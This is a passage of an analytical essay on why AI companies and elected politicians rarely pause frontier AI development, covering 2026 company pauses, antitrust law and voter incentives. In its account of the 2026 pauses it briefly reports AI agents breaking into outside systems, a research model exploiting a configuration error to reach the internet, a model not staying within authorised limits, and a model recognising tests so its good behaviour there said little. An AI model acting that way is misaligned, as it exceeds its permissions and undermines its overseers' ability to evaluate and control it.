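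Suppose the laboratory in the first example is worth $1.5 trillion, and a disaster would make it worthless. A one-year pause costs it $15 billion, or 1% of its value, by turning a $10 billion surplus into a $5 billion loss. If the laboratory then catches up and its customers return, the pause has to lower the chance of disaster by one percentage point to break even. If the customers never return, the laboratory loses about a quarter of its value, and the pause has to lower the chance by about 25 points.

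A pause across the whole industry falls between these cases. Customers have no better product to switch to, but every company's future profits arrive a year late. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that delay lowers the company's value by about 9%, so the pause has to reduce risk by about nine percentage points to make up for it.

Suppose the laboratory puts the total danger at 10% and thinks it is responsible for a third of that. Pausing alone would remove only about three percentage points, which is enough to make the pause worthwhile for shareholders if customers come back, but far too little if they don't. Even a joint pause would be worthwhile for them only if it removed nearly all the danger. If the laboratory put the danger at 25%, a joint pause would need to remove only a little over a third of it.

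Anthropic appears to expect that its losses from a pause would be permanent. Mowshowitz interprets its prospectus to mean that its central plan is to have AI improve AI, that it would lose to its rivals if this failed, and that it will not slow down alone. A company with those beliefs could still find pausing alone too expensive, even if it gained from reliable products, patient customers and lower compute bills. This calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else, which the directors of a public benefit corporation may also consider.

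## What happened when AI companies tried to slow down

Anthropic used to promise that it would stop developing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

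The change has some logic, because stopping may not make anyone much safer if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model. But in the pacing model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a developer with a larger lead also gives up more by slowing down. Anthropic has therefore kept open the option of pausing when it is ahead, which is when it would lose the most by doing so.

*Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that in April 2025 OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the competitor's. Even so, if every company has a clause like this, the least careful one influences the standards of all the others.

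OpenAI's charter also contains a much older promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the charter has no test for which projects qualify or when they are close enough, so OpenAI may never have to act on it. Anthropic would consider pausing if it were well ahead, and OpenAI has promised to stop competing if it is behind, so neither commitment requires a company to stop when the two are level.

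### The pauses of 2026

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. OpenAI then helped shape the wording of the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Altman told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down. But the letter did not commit any of the signatories' employers to slowing down.

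In the summer and autumn, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside systems during testing. Several of the year's pauses followed these incidents. The table lists the main pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| When | Company | What stopped | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | About four months | The model's hacking ability |
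| By 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks | Agent incident, and Astra's hacking ability |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Some weeks | The same |
| By 31 August | Anthropic | External cyber tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Agent incidents |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Agent incident |
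| From 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date given | Unauthorised behaviour in tests |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment work |

The Mythos delay was the longest, but it applied to the model's release and did not stop Anthropic from developing new models. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, the delay that set the company back the most that year came in the same months that it weakened its formal promise to pause.

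During its summer pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well, while it secured its research systems and monitored them more closely. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that the engineers could work on security. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI with Meta, which was speeding up. Anthropic's pause overlapped with OpenAI's, but Anthropic was dealing with its own security problems, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). There is no sign that either company stopped because the other had.

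OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Rodriguez reports that outside testers had told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe. About half the time, the model recognised that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests was weak evidence of safety. The pause had given OpenAI time to secure its systems, but it ended without settling whether Astra was safe.

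### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warned of a commercially driven race to the bottom and argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. According to Business Standard, he had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when models could not yet act coherently on their own. By 2026 they were helping to build their successors. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well.

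He proposed three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out.

1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

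Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone and which would not directly slow its research. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do it too. The day before the essay appeared, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) summarised a Bloomberg report that Altman had raised the idea of a joint slowdown with his staff but expected consensus among the laboratories to be difficult.

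Two days after the essay, Altman explained what he had agreed to. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes him as writing, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'." He accepted that safety work would make progress slower than it could be. OpenAI had begun to write a "safety case" before any reinforcement learning run that it expected to make a model much more capable. A safety case is an explicit argument that a training run is safe enough to start.

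Hassabis thought Amodei's direction was right but that "the details need working through", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports. He linked the essay to his July proposal for an industry standards body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. But Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

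Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them might reduce misuse, but companies would then know less about each other's progress, which makes pacing harder to sustain, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

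Outside evaluators could offset some of this secrecy, but only if they get the access they were promised. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged at the end of November that Anthropic and OpenAI had given evaluators some access, but not to everything an employee would see. He said this was partly because the companies need to protect their intellectual property. Competition can therefore weaken even a safety measure that both companies have endorsed.

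### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, eight days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models and stopped using them inside the company. A research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it resumed the training and internal use on 1 October, in a statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

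OpenAI spent part of the pause having teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and used them to reach the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on. The pause therefore also helped outsiders, including OpenAI's competitors, who could install the corrected version of Brotli without pausing their own work.

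Rival companies did not stop. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause and ten days after its chief executive had called for slower progress. Anthropic may not have known about the pause then, because the news came out only around 25 September. But there is no public record of any rival pausing after that either, and Google announced the first of its Gemini 4 models on 30 September.

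OpenAI gave up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September and attributes it to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Such a model might also have driven customers away, since a business that gives an AI agent its records needs the agent to follow instructions.

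Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, the last of which Google said ranked first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, shortly before it sold shares to the public. Customers who wanted a newer model than OpenAI's could therefore get one elsewhere. These releases don't prove that Google or Anthropic sped up because OpenAI had slowed down, since they must have started work on the models earlier.

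### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company's chief executive again argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying that no particular incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if its safety work was not far enough along by January.

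The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and set a 14-day wait before any new model that advances the frontier may be used for research on more capable models. Safety research is exempt.

Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads by three months, six weeks is about half its lead. Under Gan's assumptions about the value of a head start, finishing six weeks later would cut a lab's chance of beating one equal rival only from 50% to about 47%. This assumes none of the delay is made up, but Anthropic's researchers can keep working on other things in the meantime.

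The delay is also small compared with Anthropic's recent speedup. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if Anthropic lost six full weeks of progress, it would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did at the old pace. Nine such delays would add up to the extra year that Amodei wanted.

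Tech Trenches raises the more basic doubt that outsiders cannot verify the delay, because they never saw Anthropic's original schedule and will not see pretraining begin. Anthropic had also told investors about the delay in its October prospectus, where it listed slower progress as a business risk. A false statement in a prospectus can have serious legal consequences, which is a good reason to believe that the delay was real. But because the prospectus had already disclosed the delay, the November announcement told rivals little that was new.

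Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors clearly did not punish the company for the delay, but the rise is weak evidence of what they thought of it, because Anthropic was also being added to a major share index that day, which forces some funds to buy.

No other company announced a matching delay that day. OpenAI published a proposal for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, based first on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. A week earlier, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked developers to agree on how to measure progress and what monitoring they would need before crossing each threshold. By the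 end of November, both companies had slowed down alone and were asking for rules that would make their competitors do the same.

### Why rivals cannot simply sign a deal

A company can decide by itself to pause without breaking US competition law, but an agreement between competitors to pause might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", and Felstead explains that the agreement is the key element of the offence. If several companies watch each other and slow down in parallel, courts do not treat that alone as a conspiracy.

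Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against the harm they do to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output without asking whether the particular agreement did any harm. A court could easily see a joint pause as a restriction on output, because it would limit the models that companies develop and supply. The Justice Department can bring criminal charges in such cases, and the Federal Trade Commission, state governments and private customers can all sue.

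In Olson's example, producers would all earn more if they all produced less. Their customers are better off when the producers fail to cooperate, and antitrust law exists partly to prevent such cooperation. An agreement among AI companies to pause would have a different purpose, but it could look much like a cartel.

A safety motive may not be much of a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies defending a joint pause would make an argument similar to the society's.

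Courts have been more lenient where competitors must cooperate for a product to exist, as sports teams must agree on the rules of a game. Felstead thinks that labs which relied on an independent auditor and objective tests could try to argue for similar leniency. The comparison seems strained, because a lab can sell a model without agreeing on anything with its rivals.

Antitrust law is a particular problem if the race is a stag hunt, in which each company would stop if it trusted the others to stop too. The obvious way to create that trust is for the companies to promise each other that they will stop, but making that promise may break antitrust law.

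### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme that would stop development only when tests found something dangerous. Felstead describes its five steps.

1. Developers have their frontier models tested for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, stops work on similar models, and does not publish related research.
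3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume only when they meet certain safety thresholds.

The third step matters most for incentives. A laboratory that reports a failed test would normally give its rivals an advantage, but under this scheme rivals with similar models have to stop too. The scheme could still fail, since every rival would have a reason to argue that its own model wasn't similar. OpenAI's September pause was much like this scheme without the third step. OpenAI stopped after an incident rather than a failed test, fixed what it found and resumed, and no other company had to do anything.

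Alaga and Schuett consider four versions, which differ a lot in legal risk.

- **Voluntary pausing.** Companies make no commitments and stop only under public pressure. Felstead sees little antitrust risk here, because there is no agreement.
- **A pausing agreement.** Companies sign a contract to test, notify each other and stop. This has a considerable risk of counting as an illegal restriction on output.
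- **A mutual auditor.** Each company signs separately with the same auditor, which tells all of them to pause when one model fails. The companies never make a deal with each other directly, but one company's failure still restricts another's output, so the risk remains.
- **A legal requirement.** Companies that pause because a law or regulation tells them to do not violate antitrust law.

The safest versions are therefore the one that binds nobody and the one that needs a government.

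WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in September, soon after Amodei's essay. The consumers claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would slow improvements to their paid subscriptions. The case appears to be unresolved, with no reported ruling by early December. To win, the plaintiffs would have to show that the companies actually made an agreement. Broadly similar public statements are weak evidence of one, especially when the companies kept releasing models, but private discussions between them could be stronger evidence.

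Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Altman argued that companies could start on their own safety measures without waiting for an antitrust exemption. Both can be right, because the law is an obstacle to a binding agreement to pause but does not prevent a company from extending its own pause by a month or publishing enough about its progress for others to see that it has stopped.

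### Whether a freeze would protect the leaders

Smaller companies have a different objection. They argue that a slowdown would favor the companies already ahead. David Bellamy is a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI with backing from the United Arab Emirates. He estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and he told NPR that whoever has the strongest model would dominate the market in an industry-wide freeze. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the few laboratories with the most computing power, money and customers.

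These companies have commercial reasons to oppose a freeze, but people without such reasons share the concern. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that smaller rivals that can no longer compete on quality have to sell to a larger company or close. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that racing for market share leads to bad outcomes but asks why Amodei should set the pace when his company is winning.

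Whether a freeze would protect the leaders depends on what it freezes. If every company has to stop where it is, a firm six months behind stays six months behind. If the rule caps capability instead, that firm can keep working until it reaches the cap, while the leaders wait and lose their advantage. Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. If that rule applied only to models that advance the frontier, Bellamy's institute could carry on as before. Two 90-day waits would let it make up its six months, provided the leaders made no progress by other means. Coordinated pausing would have a similar effect, because it stops models that resemble a dangerous one but not weaker models.

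This answers Bellamy's argument better than Frosst's. During a pause the leaders would keep their customers and could go on building data centres, so a smaller company might catch up on capability and still struggle to sell its model. Rules also cost money to follow. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that only large firms can afford the lawyers and that these firms would end up writing the rules. An exemption for models below the frontier would spare most start-ups that cost, but not those hoping to reach the frontier later.

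Letting smaller companies catch up during a pause would leave more developers close to the lead when it ended, and in most of the race models that makes the next stage more dangerous. A government may therefore have to choose between protecting competition and keeping the number of frontier developers small.

The pauses of 2026 did not entrench any company's lead, because none of them bound a competitor. Anthropic says it lost part of its lead by holding back Mythos, and OpenAI complained about the cost of stopping in September. A joint freeze could entrench the leaders, so that objection remains serious for any rule the leading companies help design.

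### Could the leaders have agreed?

Very few people would have to agree to a pause in the United States. The heads of the leading companies know each other, and Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis have all publicly backed slowing down in some form. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary White House accord together. With so few people involved, the question is whether they are unable to slow down or just don't want to.

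Some AI company leaders have limited power to stop development. Hassabis works for Google's parent company and could not halt its AI development on his own, and Altman needs the support of OpenAI's board and investors. But Amodei and his co-founders control a majority of the votes at Anthropic on most matters, and Musk and Zuckerberg control their companies too. Musk doubts that research will slow, Zuckerberg sees no need for the whole industry to slow down, and Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". So the record shows that leaders have been at least as unwilling as unable to stop completely.

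AI companies have had some success at slowing down without stopping altogether. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up time they could have used to train or sell models, which neither would do in a simple prisoner's dilemma. But most of these pauses also protected the company. Stopping its agents from attacking strangers helps a company avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, and guarding its models against theft keeps rivals from copying them. A profit-seeking company could well do both without caring about the safety of others. The pauses ended once the company was satisfied with its own repairs, and those that stopped training lasted weeks or less.

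The companies copied each other only when doing so required little sacrifice. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators within a day, but no company is known to have matched a rival's training pause. Antitrust law may explain why the companies signed no agreement, but it didn't prevent any of them from pausing alone.

It is harder to know what the companies would do if they were sure everyone else had stopped. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant developers. Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. An agreement that included everyone would remove only the first reason. If that is his decisive reason, he is in a stag hunt, and a reliable agreement could change his mind. If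 the other two reasons are enough for him, Anthropic would keep going even if every rival stopped.

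## Why elected politicians gain little from stopping AI

AI companies could pause together without breaking antitrust law if a government ordered them to. But the politicians who would have to give that order depend on voters, and a pause is an unusual thing to ask voters to reward, because they would notice its drawbacks at once and, if it worked, would see nothing happen. Political scientists have studied how voters respond to this kind of policy, mostly in the context of floods and hurricanes.

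### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared US federal disaster spending in each county with the county's results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They added up each kind of spending over the three years before an election, then checked whether the president's party did better where spending had risen. Their regressions control for lasting differences between counties, national conditions in each election year, disaster damage and the party's previous share of the vote.

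Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 a person increased the president's party's vote share in a county by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly below zero, and its 95% confidence interval rules out a gain more than about 15% as large as the gain from the same spending on relief.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage in a single four-year election cycle and about $15 over time. These are averages, and further spending might prevent less damage per dollar because governments probably fund the most urgent work first. Despite these high returns, from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness, compared with $3.05 billion on relief.

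Healy and Malhotra found little sign that voters have short memories. Relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief over the whole three years. Voters also failed to reward preparedness projects that began and ended under one president, so confusion about who deserved the credit doesn't seem to explain the result either. Who received the money mattered much more. Relief that went directly to individuals won votes, but relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, did not, and a pause would have only shared benefits.

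Voters can change their minds after a disaster. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control. Support was even higher in Los Angeles County, although most of the spending would not directly benefit it. But the effect may not last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, so the real fall may have been smaller.

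AI could follow the same pattern. In September, Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that significant AI safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident. If so, supporters of a pause would need a proposal ready beforehand, because the public might lose interest while Congress was still writing one.

### Whether voters are the obstacle

Healy and Malhotra measured votes, so they could not tell whether people disliked preparedness or never heard about it. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short asked people directly in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024). In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Clear majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

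Respondents then rated imaginary governors who were running for re-election. Compared with not increasing spending, raising taxes and cutting other programmes to spend more on prevention added 9.9 percentage points to the share who would definitely vote for the governor. Doing the same for relief added only 1.5 points.

Survey answers may not match how people vote, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at election results. They found 11 general-election referendums between 1990 and 2022 in which state legislatures asked voters to approve disaster preparedness measures. Voters passed 82% of them, compared with 75% of all general-election referendums that state legislatures put to voters. The sample is small, and some legislatures may have waited until just after a disaster to hold the vote.

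The two studies are compatible if most voters don't know what their government has done to prevent disasters. Survey respondents were told about each governor's record, whereas few people read news stories about a flood wall that held. Politicians may be misinformed too. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief, and suggests that funding preparedness could improve their chances of re-election. Politicians who underestimate the demand for prevention have little reason to publicize their work on it, so voters don't learn who deserves credit.

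A president who paused AI would not have this publicity problem, because everyone would hear about the pause, but voters would also know whom to blame for its costs. They still could not see the disaster it prevented, which, unlike a flood, would be something they had never experienced. Gilens and colleagues acknowledge that people can strongly oppose climate policies when the personal costs are obvious. A pause that made people's pension funds fall might meet the same opposition, even from those who generally favour prevention.

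### Growth before an election

In 1975 the economist William Nordhaus proposed that governments manipulate the economy to win elections. He later wrote in *Alternative Approaches to the Political Business Cycle* that the theory arose because "voters care about the economy while politicians care about power". In his model, a government creates a boom before the election and deals with the resulting inflation afterwards, when voters have time to forget the pain. Economists call this pattern a political business cycle.

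Dubois (2016), in *Political Business Cycles 40 Years after Nordhaus*, sets out a simplified version of Nordhaus's model with two periods and an election at the end of the second. People expect inflation to be the same as in the previous period. Output rises above its normal level when inflation is higher than expected and falls below it when inflation is lower. The government loses support when output is below a target or inflation is high, and voters give less weight to the first period than to the second.

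Suppose inflation starts at 3%, and each point of unexpected inflation raises output by one unit. The government wants output two units above normal. In each period it loses support equal to twice the inflation rate, plus the square of the output shortfall. Voters give the first period half weight.

| | First period | Second period | Total support lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady policy | inflation 3%, output normal | inflation 3%, output normal | 15 |
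| Election cycle | inflation 2%, output 1 below normal | inflation 3%, output 1 above normal | 13.5 |

The government does better by causing a recession first and a boom just before the vote. If voters remembered both periods equally well, it would have no reason to cause the recession.

The evidence for such cycles is mixed. According to *Historical Political Business Cycles in the United States*, the strongest American case is Richard Nixon's first term, when the government restrained the economy for two years and then stimulated it before the 1972 election. But *Political Cycles in OECD Economies*, by Alberto Alesina and Nouriel Roubini, tested the theory on three decades of data from 18 developed economies and generally rejected it for output and unemployment. Economists also disagree about whether spending more before an election wins votes.

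Governments therefore probably can't time booms very well. But they have a reason to avoid a pause even if they can't, because voters tend to re-elect governments when the economy is doing well, a better-established finding that Nordhaus built on. A government that stopped frontier training would put some of the technology companies' huge investment in AI at risk, and people who lost work or savings as a result would know that the government's decision was the cause.

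If voters do forget, politicians would lose the fewest votes by pausing AI right after an election. This timing helps less in the United States than elsewhere, because Americans elect the whole House of Representatives every two years.

### A model of the decision

A small model with invented numbers shows how these incentives combine. In it, a politician who cares only about re-election decides whether to order a pause.

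- The pause costs g percentage points of re-election chance through lost growth.
- It wins v points from voters who want it.
- Without a pause, there is a probability q of an AI disaster before the next election.
- A disaster would cost the politician b points.
- A pause by one government removes a fraction f of the risk, because developers elsewhere carry on.

The pause lowers the chance of a disaster by fq, so it reduces the expected blame by fqb. A politician gains from pausing when v + fqb is more than g.

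Let g = 3, q = 2%, b = 50 and f = 0.5. The avoided blame is worth 0.5 × 0.02 × 50, or half a point, so pausing helps the politician only if it wins more than 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 points from voters who want it. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| | Avoided blame, in points | Pausing pays if v is above |
|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Most other countries pause too (f = 0.9) | 0.9 | 2.1 |
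| Developers abroad replace nearly all the danger (f = 0.1) | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| A disaster within the term is more likely (q = 10%) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| The pause comes early and voters half forget it (g = 1.5) | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Harsher punishment by voters can't change this much, because the example already assumes that a disaster would end the politician's career, and a politician with an even chance of re-election has only 50 percentage points to lose. International agreement also has little effect, because even removing all of a 2% risk would raise the politician's chance of re-election by just one point. A pause that won the politician no votes would improve that chance only if the risk of a disaster before the election were above 12%.

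Much of the problem comes from short terms. A danger of 0.5% a year adds up to about 2% over four years and 9.5% over twenty. If the politician had to answer for all twenty years, the avoided blame would be worth 2.4 points, and the pause would need to win only a little over 0.6 points from its supporters. Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters remember relief for three years doesn't solve this, because a politician who has left office can't lose an election over what happens later.

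A majority in favour of a pause may not be enough either, since v counts only people who would change their vote. Suppose 60% of voters want a pause, but only 3% of them would switch to a politician who ordered one. Another 30% oppose a pause, and 10% of them would switch away from that politician. The politician gains 1.8% of the vote and loses 3%, even though twice as many voters favour the pause as oppose it.

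The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in a 1986 article, *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, that voters react more to losses than to gains, so politicians try harder to avoid blame than to earn credit. Opponents of a pause might therefore feel more strongly than supporters. Politicians who fear blame for a disaster have a reason to act, but the disaster may never come, whereas investors and workers who lose money in a pause will complain immediately. Weaver also listed ways for politicians to escape blame without choosing either side, such as keeping a question off the agenda or leaving the decision to somebody else.

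The model leaves out politicians who care about the disaster itself. Many presumably do, and one who saw a 2% chance of catastrophe might well give up 2.5 percentage points of their chance of re-election to halve that risk. The model also leaves out campaign money, which could further reduce the re-election chances of a politician who backs a pause.

### Why Trump refused

President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei proposed one. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and blamed "negative forces" for exaggerating the risks, according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reports that he accepted some regulation might be needed but didn't specify any. On 26 September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".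 *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he compared the fear of AI to climate change and the Russia investigation, both of which he has called hoaxes.

President Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle the Growth of this incredible Industry", in a social media post quoted in CoinGape's *President Trump Says US Will Not Stifle AI Growth as Industry Expands*. He said AI could be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and that the government would help the industry grow while watching for problems.

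Each of these arguments affects a different part of the model. If the danger is a hoax, q is zero and there is no blame to avoid. If AI will bring enormous growth, g is large. The China argument has two parts. Voters might punish a president who lost the American lead, and a Chinese developer could still cause the disaster during an American pause. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that restraint becomes politically harder once people see AI as a matter of national advantage. This is plausible, but Rohde does not test it.

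Trump's refusal is weak evidence that elections are what prevent a pause, because the Constitution bars him from a third term. He may still care about his party's seats in Congress or about who succeeds him, but he may also believe the danger is imaginary, as he says. If so, he would refuse even without electoral pressure.

His administration has also left the decision to others, much as Weaver described. CoinGape reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, argued that companies can slow down by themselves if they think their models are unsafe. The companies have been asking the government for common rules because they don't want to slow down alone, so each side can say that the other should act first. The White House accord of September doesn't resolve this, since it covers internal controls and outside auditors and has no legal force.

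Congress could act without a proposal from the president, but Garekar described it in mid-September as divided and inactive on AI. An individual member has even less to gain from stopping AI than a president does, because one vote out of 535 hardly changes the chance of a disaster, and each member could blame the other 534 after a disaster.

### Competition between jurisdictions

State governments have a similar problem with data centres. More than 30 US states offer tax breaks to attract them. A governor can take credit for the construction jobs straight away, while the lost tax revenue is spread over many years and many taxpayers.

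Suppose two similar states want the same data centre, which would pay $100 million in tax over its lifetime and bring other benefits worth $20 million. If neither state offers a tax break, each has an even chance of getting it and can expect to gain $60 million. If only one state offers $10 million off, it wins the data centre and gains $110 million. Its neighbour then has a reason to offer $20 million. The bidding can continue until the winning state waives all the tax, pays another $20 million in cash and gains nothing.

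This is the race to the bottom that Brandeis and Cary saw in corporate law. It could go even further with data centres, because a governor can get the credit now and leave the costs to later governors.

A state that dropped out of the competition to lower taxes would save money but do little to slow AI, since the company could build in a neighboring state. For a governor worried about an AI disaster, f is close to zero. A rule about which models companies may sell to a state's residents is harder to escape, because a company would have to give up those customers to avoid it. Large states can therefore sometimes raise standards beyond their borders, even though they compete to lower taxes.

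Federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, would end this competition over AI rules. A strict national law would stop companies from looking for the most lenient state, but a weak one would cancel the strictest state laws and put little in their place. Supporters of a pause therefore can't judge preemption without knowing what would replace the state rules.

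In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Opponents of the moratorium included Republican governors and children's advocates. The vote fits Weaver's argument, because keeping the moratorium would have meant defending the removal of protections that people already had. But letting states regulate AI was much less politically risky for senators than voting to regulate it themselves. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which spared members of Congress another vote on the question.

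### The rules that politicians do pass

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that lawmakers are too eager to regulate new technology, which seems to contradict the model. From the printing press to ChatGPT, he writes, people have marveled at inventions, then feared them, then demanded laws against them. He cites a count of more than 150 AI bills in the 2023–24 Congress. But most bills never become law, and introducing one lets a politician respond to public fear without burdening anyone. Dickinson also expects the largest technology companies to influence any rules that pass. Public fear could therefore lead to a lot of AI legislation but no pause.

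The content of an AI bill can affect whether it becomes law. In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes, keep the ability to shut their models down, and undergo yearly audits. A year later he signed a law that mainly requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and that protects employees who report dangers. New York has since adopted its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Neither law directly limits how fast a company may improve its models, and the vetoed bill would also have let companies move as fast as they liked if they took the required precautions.

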